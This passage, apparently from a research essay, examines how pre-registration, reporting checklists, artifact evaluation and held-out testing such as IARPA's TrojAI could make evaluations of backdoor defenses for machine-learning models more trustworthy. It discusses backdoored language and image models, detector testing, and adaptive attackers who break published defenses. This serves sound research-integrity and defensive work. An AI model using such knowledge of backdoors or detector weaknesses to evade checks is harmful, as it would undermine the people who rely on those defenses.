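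The developers of a backdoor defense may likewise assume that it doesn't affect a clean model and never run a no-attack test. They need to know about the requirement when they plan the study, because if they first see the checklist when they submit the paper, filling the gap means running new experiments. Compulsory results tables, like those that US law requires for some trials, also can't supply data that nobody collected, though a fixed threshold in the table would stop authors from choosing one that hides an inconvenient harm.

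### When somebody checks the manuscript

The most successful editorial experiment added a person to check the reporting. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues worked with *BMJ Open*, which already required a CONSORT checklist with reports of randomised trials. All 24 manuscripts came with one. Even so, they adequately reported an average of only four to five of the eight core items the team examined.

For 12 of the manuscripts, chosen at random, a PhD student who knew CONSORT well used the authors' checklist to find the relevant passages and judged whether each item was fully reported. He then wrote a list of specific requests, such as a request to name the exact method used to generate the random sequence, with an example of good practice for each. The editor sent the list to the authors with the ordinary reviews.

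After revision, manuscripts in the group that received requests adequately reported an average of 7.0 of the eight items, compared with 5.7 in the control group. The difference was 1.4 items after adjusting for starting scores (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.6). Nine authors in each group returned a revised manuscript. Six manuscripts in the group that received requests reached the full score. Only one control manuscript had a full score, and it had started with one.

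The sample was small, at 24 manuscripts from one journal. *BMJ Open* rejected six of them after review, so the team estimated their final scores using a rule that gave credit for rejecting badly reported work. The benefit does not depend on that rule, because it was slightly larger among the 18 manuscripts that authors revised. A more serious limitation is that the team scored only the eight items that the student had asked about. The experiment therefore shows that authors supply specific items when asked, but it does not show that their papers become more complete in general.

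Other trials of expert reviewers had mixed results. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) tested two additions to normal peer review, separately and together: a statistical reviewer, and a suggestion that the ordinary reviewers use a checklist such as CONSORT. The statistical reviewer improved the manuscripts, but the suggestion had no clear benefit. In 2011 the same group tested an extra review against reporting guidelines. Speich and colleagues count that trial among those with a strong improvement, but Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, who include its lead author, call the effect slightly positive and smaller than expected, which is probably the safer description.

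Two non-randomised comparisons also favour active enforcement. In research cited by Hair and colleagues, reporting improved more at ten *Nature* journals that made a checklist compulsory when authors first revised their papers than at comparable journals. In a study cited by Shamseer and colleagues, abstracts of trial reports were more complete in journals that took active steps, such as emailing authors to ask for a revision in line with CONSORT, than in journals with no such policy.

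In the successful trial, the intervention probably worked because somebody had the specific job of comparing the manuscript with the checklist, and the authors received a precise list of what was missing while the journal could still reject them. In the ARRIVE trial, the authors vouched for their own papers, and in the reminder trials the checking fell to reviewers who already had another job. The length of the checklist doesn't explain the difference, because the long ARRIVE checklist failed and so did the ten items that Speich and colleagues sent reviewers. Timing doesn't explain it either, because WebCONSORT failed even though it reached authors during revision, just as the student's requests did.

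The items also have to be clear enough for two people to agree on them. Assessors in the ARRIVE trial agreed almost perfectly on whether a paper's title named the species, but they agreed no more often than chance on whether the paper specified the unit of analysis for at least one statistical test. For backdoor papers, "reports clean accuracy on a model without a backdoor" is close to the species item, while "considers an adaptive attacker" is closer to the unit-of-analysis item.

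Expert checking is slow. The student at *BMJ Open* took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript to check eight items. At that rate, checking the 183 defense papers in the *SoK* survey would take about 265 hours. Less experienced people may be able to do some of the work. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that junior researchers with some training and an online tool spotted inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process had. The study measured only detection, not whether the papers would have improved as a result.

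Dedicated checkers may also help with switched outcomes. *Discrepancy review* (2022), a small feasibility study, gave two journals reviewers whose only task was to compare manuscripts with their registrations. They checked 21 manuscripts, and the authors addressed most of their comments. The study had no control group, so we don't know how many of the discrepancies the ordinary reviewers would have caught.

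## What machine learning has already tried

Leading machine learning conferences have required reporting checklists since 2019, and some security conferences now have people run the authors' code. Researchers have tried pre-registration only on a small scale.

### The NeurIPS checklist and code policy

More of the papers in the *SoK* survey came from NeurIPS than from any other conference, so its rules directly affect research on backdoor defenses. In 2019 NeurIPS began requiring a reproducibility checklist with every submission, partly inspired by *Nature*'s life sciences checklist. It also said it expected researchers to release the code for accepted papers, but did not make this a condition of publication.

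*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) cites figures from the organisers' report on NeurIPS 2019. Authors said code was available for 38.8% of submissions, but reviewers found it for only 27.7%, so more than a quarter of the claims were wrong unless the reviewers overlooked some links. By the final versions, 74.4% of accepted papers linked to code, up from under half in 2018. It is unclear how much of the rise came from the policy, since 64% of accepted papers at ICML, another leading conference, also had links in 2019. Only 34% of NeurIPS reviewers called the checklist useful for evaluating the submission, though they could also answer that they had not read it.

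In 2021 NeurIPS adopted a broader paper checklist, which also covers ethics and effects on society. In the 2025 version, authors answer yes, no or not applicable and add a short justification. The conference rejects papers without review if the checklist is missing, but it accepts a "no" that the authors explain. The questions cover limitations, error bars, code and compute, among other topics. Under the guidance on compute, authors should also disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for instance because of failed runs. This at least acknowledges unreported experiments, but authors can comply without describing them. None of the questions covers whether authors chose their outcomes before seeing the results.

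Despite the question on compute, only about 5% of the defense papers in the *SoK* survey report execution time. This may be partly because of the question's wording, since an author can truthfully answer yes after naming the hardware and the total hours, without reporting how much time the defense adds for a user.

### What authors answered in language processing

Conferences on language processing introduced a similar checklist in 2020. Magnusson and colleagues analysed the answers for 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Several items cover gaps in backdoor defense papers, such as the average runtime of each method, the number of training runs, and the mean and spread of the results. Authors had to complete the checklist but did not have to include the information in their papers, so they could answer no to every item and still submit.

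Overall, 62.7% of the answers were yes. As a baseline, Magnusson and colleagues used 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed. A team including Smith and Dodge had checked those papers by hand for ten of the items. Accepted papers in 2020 and 2021 apparently reported eight of the ten more often, including some on efficiency. This comparison is biased in the checklist's favor, because the later figures come from authors' own claims and the 2018 figures from outside readers. For example, 45.9% of submissions in the new data claimed to link to code. If these authors overclaimed as much as NeurIPS authors did, the true figure was about 33%.

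After the initial rise, no item's rate differed by more than 6.6 percentage points between conferences, except for a few items affected by changes to the form. The four conferences took place within about a year, so a slow improvement could have gone unnoticed.

Submissions with more yes answers on the checklist were accepted more often, but those that answered yes to every item were accepted less often than this trend would predict. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked every box just to get through the form. If so, reviewers seem to have judged the paper rather than the checklist.

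Less reassuringly, authors could often answer "no" on the checklist and still have their paper accepted. Some had collected new data but admitted that they neither shared it nor described how they had collected it. The conferences accepted about 29% of these submissions, compared with 39% of all submissions. A rule that only requires defense papers to state whether they report clean accuracy would presumably let through many that don't report it.

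The conferences did not publish these answers. Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing them to make authors more accountable, and EMNLP, one of the largest language-processing conferences, released the checklists of all the papers it accepted in 2025. By then the form had been replaced by the longer Responsible NLP Research Checklist, which has 23 questions. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected all 3,214 checklists. They extracted the answers with a language model, checked 71 of the forms by hand, and found three errors in 2,911 items.

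Many authors had filled in the form carelessly. Of the 1,809 checklists from the main track, 281 (15.5%) contradicted themselves, although the paper's abstract gives a figure of 6%. Some authors, for example, answered that they had neither used nor created scientific artifacts, such as datasets, and then that they had documented them. Authors who answer no to a detailed question are supposed to explain why. Of 2,074 such explanations, 213 (about 10%) were blank and another 721 had ten words or fewer. Jinnath and Zhao count both groups as failures, which gives their headline figure of 44.9%. That seems harsh, since ten words can be enough to explain why a question doesn't apply.

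Authors who answer yes to a checklist question must cite the section that contains the information. The worst checklist had more than 40 references to fewer than five sections, so a reviewer would have had to search most of the paper for each answer. Some authors cited their "Limitations" section as a discussion of potential risks even though it covered only technical shortcomings.

Authors answered yes far more often to checklist questions about experiments than to those about harm. About 53% dismissed the question on potential risks, even though it applied to every paper. Medical researchers have likewise been slower to report harms than benefits.

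As far as Jinnath and Zhao know, the authors were aware that EMNLP would publish their answers, so publicity didn't make everyone careful, though the answers might have been worse without it. Jinnath and Zhao mostly compared the answers with one another rather than with the papers, so we don't know how many of the yes answers were false. They propose, among other remedies, a minimum word count for explanations, which would prevent blank explanations but could also lead authors to write longer excuses.

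### Running the authors' code

Security conferences have tried something closer to the dedicated checker who succeeded at *BMJ Open*. USENIX Security introduced artifact evaluation in 2020. Once a paper is accepted, its authors can submit their code and data to a committee separate from the paper's reviewers. Committee members try to install and run the material, and they award badges for code that is available, code that works, and results they reproduce. A paper that fails a check doesn't get that badge, but it stays in the conference because it has already been accepted.

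Olszewski and colleagues found working code for only about 18% of machine-learning papers at leading security conferences. They also found that authors were not significantly more likely to share materials after the conferences introduced artifact evaluation committees. Materials that had been evaluated worked more often than others, probably in part because authors with well-kept code were more willing to submit it. Voluntary badges also miss many papers. Magnusson and colleagues report that 24.3% of papers at NAACL 2022, a language-processing conference, earned its badge for public code.

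Artifact evaluation can catch a reported number that the code does not produce, which checklists cannot. But committee members run the experiments that authors give them. If developers tested six attacks and submitted code for the four that their defense stopped, the committee could reproduce every result in the paper and award all the badges. Reproduction would also have missed the benchmark error that Xu and colleagues found behind two defense papers, because the released code also gives a flattering clean accuracy.

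Most backdoor defenses appear at AI conferences, where reviewers may look at the code but nobody is assigned to run it.

### The workshops of 2020 and 2021

NeurIPS hosted workshops on pre-registration in 2020 and 2021. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) points out that the organisers used "pre-registration" to mean what most other fields call a registered report, in which reviewers judge the plan before the results exist.

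Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) report in *Reproducibility* that the workshops attracted few submissions compared with the main conference. Neither they nor Hofman and colleagues report how many of the accepted proposals led to finished experiments. The workshops therefore show that machine learning reviewers can judge a plan without results, but not how often researchers carry out their plans.

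The format did not spread to the main conference. Hofman and colleagues see the need for qualified reviewers as its main practical difficulty, whereas plain pre-registration needs only someone to time-stamp a document. Incentives probably mattered too, since a workshop paper brings less prestige than a conference paper, and authors who wait for approval before running their experiments risk losing a race to publish. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers recommended pre-registration overall but also reported more stress and longer projects.

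### A trial with six students

Hofman and colleagues designed a lighter procedure with no reviewers. Machine-learning researchers normally use one part of their data to train the model, another to compare versions of it, and a test set that they are supposed to use only once, at the end. If they adjust the model after a poor test result and test it again, the new score will be too optimistic.

The procedure therefore uses two forms. On the first, completed before any training, researchers record the question, the outcome to predict, the data they will use and exclude, the measure of success and the methods they will compare with. They can then experiment freely until they settle on a model. Before they open the test set, they complete the second form, recording how they trained the model, whether they have already seen the test data, and anything they have changed since the first form.

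Results can depend heavily on the entries in the first form. In earlier work, some of the same researchers used one dataset to predict how widely social media posts spread. When they predicted only whether a post would be shared at least ten times, accuracy was close to 100%, mainly because few posts are shared that often. When they predicted the number of shares, the model explained about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result.

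To see how people would use the forms, the team recruited six PhD students in machine learning for individual 90-minute sessions. Each student had to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcome variables and 24 predictors. Beforehand, the students received a version of the data with the outcomes shuffled, so they could explore it without learning how the predictors related to the outcomes.

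Several students found it hard to commit to a plan. One wanted to register two versions of the problem and decide later, and others described options they might try. The experimenters had to remind several of them to be specific. One student realised during training that a different way of filling in missing answers would have been better but kept to the registered one. The team thinks that without registration, several students would have tried more than one version and chosen between them based on the training results.

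In interviews afterwards, five of the six students saw benefits in the procedure, and four said it would discourage researchers from choosing outcomes or measures after seeing results. But when asked what they would do about a disappointing test score, three described steps that involved going back to the test data. The procedure, on which they had just spent more than an hour, was meant to prevent this. Two students thought they should be able to keep updating the registration as they went along.

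This was a usability study with no control group, and two of the procedure's designers ran the sessions by video call. It can't show whether pre-registration makes published results more accurate. But it suggests that a registration form for defense papers would attract many vague entries at first, as the medical registries did, and that some researchers would need training to understand why the plan has to stay fixed.

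### PREP-Eval

The most detailed protocol so far appeared in 2026. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, set out a procedure for evaluating any AI system, with pre-registration built in. They based its structure on CRISP-DM, a standard guide to data-mining projects from the 1990s. It has six phases:

| Phase | What the evaluators do and record |
|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | Purpose of the evaluation, system to test, criteria for success, resources and risks |
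| 2. Evaluation design | Available methods, reasons for the chosen one, planned measures and analysis |
| 3. Project plan | Stages, timetable and expected outputs, followed by pre-registration of everything so far |
| 4. Data collection | Set-up, pilot tests and any resulting changes, full experiment |
| 5. Data analysis | Planned analyses, uncertainty, unexpected patterns |
| 6. Conclusions and review | Findings, lessons, and a final report that explains every deviation from the plan |

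Each phase has detailed task lists. In the first, for instance, evaluators define success in numbers, such as how wide a confidence interval they will accept. Evaluators may return to an earlier phase if a pilot test goes badly, and may add unplanned analyses. They document each change when they make it and file the final report with the original plan so that readers can compare the two.

The rules on where to register are loose. Evaluators can use a public time-stamped repository or a version-control system such as GitHub, where a project's owner can often rewrite its history. They can also keep the registration private or share it only with selected people. Privacy may be necessary for sensitive safety tests, but it prevents outsiders from checking for switched outcomes. Carro and colleagues leave open who would receive and manage the registrations.

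They illustrate the protocol with six cases:

- prompting GPT-3, an early language model, to make false statements
- fairness between language-model agents that work together
- a customer-service agent
- the diversity of automatically generated test cases
- language models that make use of metacognition, meaning knowledge about their own thinking
- a choice between two face-recognition systems

The first five cases are studies that researchers had already carried out, and the sixth is hypothetical. Three of the cases stop at the pre-registration phase.

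In the GPT-3 case, Carro and colleagues state the goal as raising the share of false statements from about 30% to more than 70%. The original study had already reported 74%, and its plan was never publicly registered. A target written down after the result is easy to hit, so the case shows how to fill in the form but not whether doing so in advance would have changed anything. The exercise was still useful as an audit, because Carro and colleagues noticed that the original study gave no margin of error for the 74%, which came from only 100 prompts. The margin is about nine percentage points either way by a standard calculation, so the true share could have been below 70%.

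Carro and colleagues advise against using the protocol for very urgent evaluations, purely exploratory work, or routine tests with settled methods. They justify the protocol partly by the success of pre-registration in medicine, but the evidence for that success is weaker than they suggest.

There is no sign that anyone else has used PREP-Eval for a new evaluation. The project's website, *PREP-Eval v1.0*, lists only the same six cases as applications, and a repository of sample evaluations is still being planned.

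### Who pre-registers now

A few groups pre-register AI evaluations. Carro and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported doing so in 2024. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, registered its protocol on the Open Science Framework and listed its deviations from it. The paper states that the registration's time stamp is earlier than its first public version, which is a weaker assurance than a date before data collection.

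Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a stricter method for studies that use language models to produce or label data. Researchers register the experiment and the kinds of model that qualify, then run it on the first qualifying model released afterwards. They can't have tuned their prompts on a model that did not yet exist, so readers don't have to trust their stated start date.

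Such cases seem to be rare. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a public database of 635 AI benchmarks with a field for a link to a pre-registration, which was filled in for 0.0% of them. The true share of pre-registered benchmarks is probably somewhat higher, because the database draws on existing catalogues and leaderboards, which may omit a link even if a pre-registration exists. Other basic information was missing too. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test.

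Medical rules transfer most directly to studies that randomise people. In these trials, researchers give only some participants access to an AI system and measure how well each group performs a task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) draws on CONSORT and sets out 33 guidelines for such trials under five principles. Its additions to CONSORT deal with problems that drug trials rarely have, such as a developer updating the model halfway through or members of the control group using a chatbot on their own. Because the guidelines are new, there is no evidence yet on whether researchers follow them. They would not cover an ordinary test of a backdoor defense, which has no human participants.

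In 2025 Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams wrote that AI research venues did not require pre-registration of experiments. As of late 2026, no machine learning or security conference appears to require it for evaluations of backdoor defenses. The closest thing to pre-registration in backdoor research is probably the dated file of predictions that Xu and colleagues kept voluntarily and hosted themselves.

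## How a defense experiment differs from a clinical trial

A dated plan is useful only if the experiments come after the date. Outsiders can often check this in medicine, because a trial needs hospitals, staff and patients, and registration is tied to a definite event, the enrolment of the first patient. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, point out that epidemiology has no such clear moment and that one is just as hard to find in NLP research. Backdoor research lacks one too, and unlike drug trials, it has to deal with attackers who can read about a defense and adapt to it.

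### Experiments run before the plan is filed

A team can test a defense many times in private before it registers a plan. At the average speed of the reruns by Abad and colleagues, one machine could test a defense against 20 attacks in 30 hours. If the defense stops only four of them, the team can register a plan to test it against those four, run the experiments again and report complete success. The plan's time stamp would be genuine, and the paper would match the plan.

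Running the experiments again after registration removes only part of this bias. A low ASR that came from a lucky run probably won't recur. But a defense that really stops those four attacks will stop them again, and readers still won't learn about the other 16. Medical researchers sometimes register late too, but outsiders can count how many do because registries record when enrolment began. They can't do the same for defense papers, because nobody records when a team first ran a defense.

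Recent machine learning papers differ widely in how much assurance they give about dates. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives the exact second at which the team froze its plan, but notes that only the team's private repository records the time. The paper also prints a hash, a code computed from the plan file, which changes if anyone edits the file. It lets a reader check that a copy of the plan is unaltered, but not when the team wrote it. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) is more open. Its team released the plan with all later amendments and listed every registered prediction, including the failures. The team had also named in advance seven results that would count heavily against its ideas, and two of them occurred. A team that had searched privately for flattering results would be unlikely to publish such a list.

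An independent registry would show when a plan was registered, but not when the first experiment was run. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* adds that pre-registration doesn't constrain what researchers do afterwards. Commercial tools that log training runs are little help, since authors decide what to log and which logs to share. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) tried to build an automatic check that its work followed its plan, but never got it working.

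*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a registration form on which researchers disclose how many versions they tried during development and whether early results shaped the hypothesis, and confirm that data collection hasn't begun. A dishonest author can still lie on the form. But at present the team with 20 attacks can leave out 16 of them without making a false statement, and with the form it would have to make one to hide them.

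A stronger remedy is to test on something that didn't exist when the developers filed the plan. Thomas and colleagues proposed this for studies that use language models, partly because results from trying many variants on one model often fail to carry over to another. The developers of a backdoor defense could register a rule for choosing the test, such as using the first attack of a given type that other researchers publish with working code after a certain date. The rule would have to be precise enough for a stranger to apply, or the developers could still pick among several candidates.

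With registered reports, authors can run every experiment before they submit the plan, but they gain less from doing so because the journal's decision no longer depends on a good result. Reviewers can also ask for a dataset or an attack that the authors didn't propose, which is probably the greater benefit. Registered reports also take up reviewers' time, and Søgaard and colleagues note that the reviewers are the same people as the researchers.

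Because authors can rerun an experiment privately before registering it, a registry that only stores dated plans can't show that they didn't choose their settings after seeing the results. A regime in which someone else chooses part of the test could still do so.

### Test models that the developers never see

The largest example of such a regime in backdoor research is TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor.) It began in 2020 and, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, focused mostly on detectors that examine a finished model. Contracted teams wrote the detectors, and a separate group, centred on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trained 19,264 models for testing them, about half with backdoors.

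In a typical round, NIST divided the models into training, test, and holdout sets and published only the training set. Each team packaged its detector as self-contained software, and NIST ran the package on the test set using its own machines, without network access. The team saw its score and could submit again roughly every 12 hours. The holdout set was meant to reveal whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions. Because NIST ran the detectors itself, teams could not inspect the test models by hand.

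NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) gives the first holdout results. Each detector had to output the probability that a model contained a backdoor, and NIST scored the answers by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Always answering "50%" gives a score of 0.69, and the target was a score below half of that. Five entries from four teams met the target on the test set, and three of those entries met it again on the holdout set. NIST concluded that the teams collectively had not over-fitted. The other two entries missed the target by less than their margins of error, so the results are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it for every team.

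A later analysis of the fourth round supports this. Detectors often did better on the published training models than on the secret ones, but not significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set. The final report shows this for only three teams. Over many more submissions, scores can leak information about a secret test. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition that had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. Its organisers acknowledged the risk. Capping submissions reduces it. The Trojan Detection Challenge accepted five submissions a day on a validation set but only five in total on the test set, according to its *Tracks* page.

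Secret test models protect against tuning to those particular models, but they don't show that a detector works on others. When NIST tested detectors from three image rounds on models from the other rounds, most did much worse than in their own round, although one team's detectors carried over better as the programme went on. Performance could also depend on the strength of the backdoor. In one round on large language models, which included only backdoors with an attack success rate above 95%, four teams' best detectors separated backdoored from clean models perfectly. On 12 models with weaker backdoors, the same detectors' performance varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors made little difference. NIST warns on its website that leaderboard scores apply only to the dataset tested and don't indicate a detector's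 general quality.

The programme also changed its main measure partway through. Teams had been spending a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid cross-entropy's harsh penalties, for example by never answering 0% or 100%, so the organisers switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. In a drug trial this would be a change of primary outcome. It is less worrying here because the organisers made it openly and for every team, and had no detector of their own to promote.

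An outside tester must also publish every result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best. In a simulation, a company that tested 20 versions raised its expected top score by about 50 points, though its models were no better on average. TrojAI's public leaderboard listed all submissions as well as each team's best.

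Held-out testing therefore works well against private reruns, but it is expensive. None of TrojAI's three rounds on large language models had a holdout set, and two had only 12 and 21 test models. The programme also left out defenses that search the training data for poisoned examples. A conference could probably run similar tests for small image models, which are cheap to train, but it would need a sponsor for large language models.

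### An attacker who responds to the defense

Unlike a disease in a clinical trial, an attacker can read the defense paper and adapt to it. The most important test of a defense may therefore be one that nobody has thought of when researchers register their plan. Other researchers have repeatedly re-tested published defenses with adaptive attacks and overturned the original claims. The TrojAI report describes defenses based on rules of thumb as "easily broken" in this way.

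The difference also reverses an argument about negative results. In the discussion by Søgaard and colleagues, one speaker says that a claim such as "this technique helps" needs only one setting in which it does, whereas showing that it never helps would require testing every setting. Security claims have the opposite problem. If authors claim that their defense stops any attacker with certain resources, one success by such an attacker refutes the claim, and no number of failed attacks can prove it. A plan that names five known attacks can therefore support a claim about little more than those five.

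But authors can register the terms of the test without knowing the attack: what the attacker knows about the defense, what share of the training data the attacker may alter, how much compute the attacker may use, and what counts as success. Clinical trials can also defer decisions if the plan states the rule for making them, and Vaccaro's form has a similar option for experiments in stages.

The plan also needs a stopping rule. Suppose each new idea for an attack has an independent 10% chance of defeating a certain defense. The defense then has a 59% chance of surviving five ideas but only a 4% chance of surviving 30. Authors who may stop whenever they like can try five ideas and then call the defense robust. A registered rule might require the attackers to work for a set number of weeks, or until they succeed, and to report every attempt.

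The attackers should also be people other than the defense's authors. Authors have little incentive to break their own defense, and even honest ones may overlook the assumption it depends on. The Trojan Detection Challenge shows one way to divide the work. In a separate track, teams received backdoor specifications and built models meant to be hard to detect. The organisers' server verified that the models met the specifications and then tested a standard detector on them. The competition therefore didn't test anyone's new defense, but a conference could use the same arrangement to do that.

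A test by an outside attacker is only as strong as the attacker's skill and effort. TrojAI's own testers built its backdoors, and the final report acknowledges that many early rounds used simple attacks and that the programme did limited work on advanced ones. The plan's limits on the attacker may also be unrealistic. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that developers who rely on safety evaluations should state and justify their assumptions, including that they have considered all the relevant threats, but think many such assumptions can't currently be justified well. For a backdoor defense, developers would have to explain, for instance, why a real attacker couldn't alter more data than the plan allows or learn the defense's settings.

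For defenses with a mathematical guarantee, the attacker's ingenuity doesn't matter within the stated limits, and authors have less to specify in the plan. For other defenses, adaptive attacks change the form of the registration and the meaning of a good result. The authors can report that a named group failed to break the defense under fixed rules by a certain date, but someone may still break it the following month.

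### Inventing a method and testing it

Most defense papers describe an invention. Researchers try an idea, see where it fails and change it, so a plan written at the start would soon be out of date. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, note that even psychologists disagree about whether pre-registration suits the development of methods.

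Søgaard and colleagues discuss pre-registration in language processing through a dialogue between Zeny, who favours it, and Socart, who doubts it. They assume that reviewers would assess each plan, which demands more than a time stamp. Socart mainly worries that researchers would choose safe hypotheses and neglect the open-ended work that produces surprises. Zeny replies that exploratory work would only need to be labelled, not registered. Socart answers that the boundary is unclear, and that if registered papers gain prestige, supervisors will steer students away from exploring.

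Several of Socart's other arguments are weaker for backdoor research. One is that researchers who must register before collecting data could do only one registered study per dataset, while most papers in the field reuse existing data. Backdoor researchers can make new test cases by training new models, as NIST did thousands of times. They can explore on one batch and save another for the final test. Socart also fears that researchers would rush to register ideas to claim them, discouraging others from pursuing them. Hofman and colleagues point out that registries can reduce this by letting authors keep a time-stamped plan private until publication. However, two groups might then do the same study without knowing it.

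In the end, Søgaard and colleagues recommend pre-registration only for confirmatory work in areas where mistakes are harmful, such as medical or legal decision support. They consider it less urgent where researchers can replicate results easily and a false finding does little harm. Backdoor defenses fit both descriptions to some extent, because other people can rerun them but a user who trusts a useless defense may deploy a backdoored model. The dialogue contains no data on how registration affects research in the field, so it is more useful as a list of risks than as evidence that they would occur.

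Vaccaro is more confident about pre-registering experiments that treat AI agents as participants, as psychologists treat people. Horton and colleagues had written that pre-registration makes little sense for an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more, because expense no longer discourages researchers from trying variations until one works. To demonstrate this, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number influence an estimate, using 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and other choices. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong effects in the opposite direction, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion.

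Vaccaro thinks the danger is smaller in ordinary machine learning benchmarks, because fixed test sets and standard measures leave researchers fewer choices. Tests of backdoor defenses fall between these benchmarks and studies that query language models. Each run takes far more compute than a query, but researchers choose their own attacks, datasets and poisoning rates, and the reruns in *SoK* show how much those choices affect the outcome.

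This argument has a weakness, because being able to repeat experiments easily also makes pre-registration easier to evade. That strengthens the case for some safeguard but weakens the case for pre-registration, unless researchers also disclose earlier runs or outsiders choose the test. Vaccaro also cites findings that pre-registered psychology studies report smaller effects and more null results. As with registered trials in medicine, though, the researchers who register may differ from those who don't.

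A workable compromise is to register only the final test of a defense, not its development. Drug developers likewise modify compounds for years before a trial, and the journal editors' rule doesn't cover that work. Researchers would register the defense test when they freeze the code and settings. If part of the method still needs tuning for each new model, they could register how they will search for good settings, as Bell and Kampman suggest for cases where researchers can't predict the settings themselves. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) proposes a similar division for AI evaluations in general. The evaluator fills in a declaration before opening the final holdout data, and anyone doing exploratory work reserves new evidence for a later confirmation.

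Because defense research is exploratory, researchers cannot register a whole project, but they can register the final test. This is difficult in practice because a conference paper usually both introduces a defense and tests it, so a registration rule would have to apply to only part of the paper. Papers without a registered test could still be published, labelled as exploratory.

### Who could require registration

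A defense experiment has no patients to protect and normally needs nobody's permission. In medicine, ethics committees see a trial's protocol before the trial begins, and regulators can demand results. Registration became normal there because a group of leading journals jointly required it, so authors couldn't avoid the rule by submitting elsewhere. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, also requires registration.

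Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams favour a pre-registration mandate for AI research but acknowledge that publishing venues and reviewers would have to agree to it. If one conference acted alone, authors could send their papers to another with a deadline a few months later. The number of organisations wouldn't prevent an agreement, since the nine conferences in the *SoK* survey are fewer than the 11 journals that announced the medical rule. But these conferences publish papers on every part of AI or security, and only a tiny share are about backdoor defenses, so their organisers have little reason to negotiate a common rule for backdoor defense papers.

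Short deadlines seriously hinder registered reports but are much less of a problem for time-stamped plans, which authors can file in an afternoon. Vaccaro suggests that conferences begin by asking authors whether they pre-registered and, if not, why not. Funders could go further and make registration a condition of a grant. That would not depend on the conferences, but it would not cover companies that pay for their own research.

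*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a short online post, considers a voluntary registry linked to a journal that would accept negative results. The post gives several reasons for doubt: some safety research is private, some results may be too dangerous to publish, and researchers may not want to spend time writing up failures for a venue with little prestige. It concludes that the idea is probably not worthwhile and suggests small grants for writing up negative results instead. For backdoor defenses, the concern about dangerous results applies mainly to successful adaptive attacks, which a registry could record without publishing the method.

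The lack of a common rule requiring registration matters more than the lack of a regulator. Without such a rule, mainly careful authors would register, and those who report results selectively could stay out. The lack of a regulator matters less because even in medicine, regulators rarely punish anyone and journals often ignore switched outcomes.

### Re-running the code instead

Researchers can't restart a clinical trial with the same patients and a different treatment, but anyone with the code and a suitable computer can rerun a defense, including on datasets and attacks that the original paper never mentioned. This is the strongest reason to think backdoor research needs a registry less than medicine does. Abad and colleagues didn't know what the developers of the 16 defenses had planned, but they still found that several failed in common settings.

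Vaccaro objects that shared code lets others reproduce only the experiment the authors chose to publish, and that it leaves finding better tests to reviewers, who rarely have the time, even though the authors already know what else they tried. The objection holds for repeating the published experiments but is weaker against independent tests in new settings. Bell and Kampman distinguish between checking a result with the original code and checking a conclusion by independent methods. They cite *Many Labs*, a psychology project in which many laboratories repeated well-known experiments, and recommend that machine learning researchers try to reproduce important findings without the original code.

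A good independent test is more useful than a registry entry to someone deciding whether to use a defense. The test can show whether the defense works on a particular kind of model, even if the user never learns whether its authors were selective. A registered, honestly reported study on CIFAR-10 would provide little evidence about how well the defense works on ImageNet.

Replicating the 183 papers in the survey at the pace of the *SoK* reruns, over ten days of computing per defense, would take more than five years on one machine, or about six weeks on 50. A large institution could afford the computing, at least for image models. Getting other people's code to run would be harder, and replicators would still miss the defenses whose code doesn't work. Replications may also appear years after other researchers have begun to rely on a result.

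Replicators also can't test a defense that nobody published. If ten teams try the same idea and only one succeeds, by choosing a convenient dataset, replication can show that the published version is unreliable but not that the other nine teams failed. A registry would reveal those failures only if the teams had filed plans before giving up, and most wouldn't have if teams register only the final test of a promising defense. Grants for writing up failed defenses might recover more of this information than compulsory registration would.

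## Which outcomes a defense study can fix in advance

A registered plan for a defense's final test has to list the test settings. Even a useless defense will look good in some settings, and researchers could otherwise choose those afterwards.

### Why authors must fix the test grid

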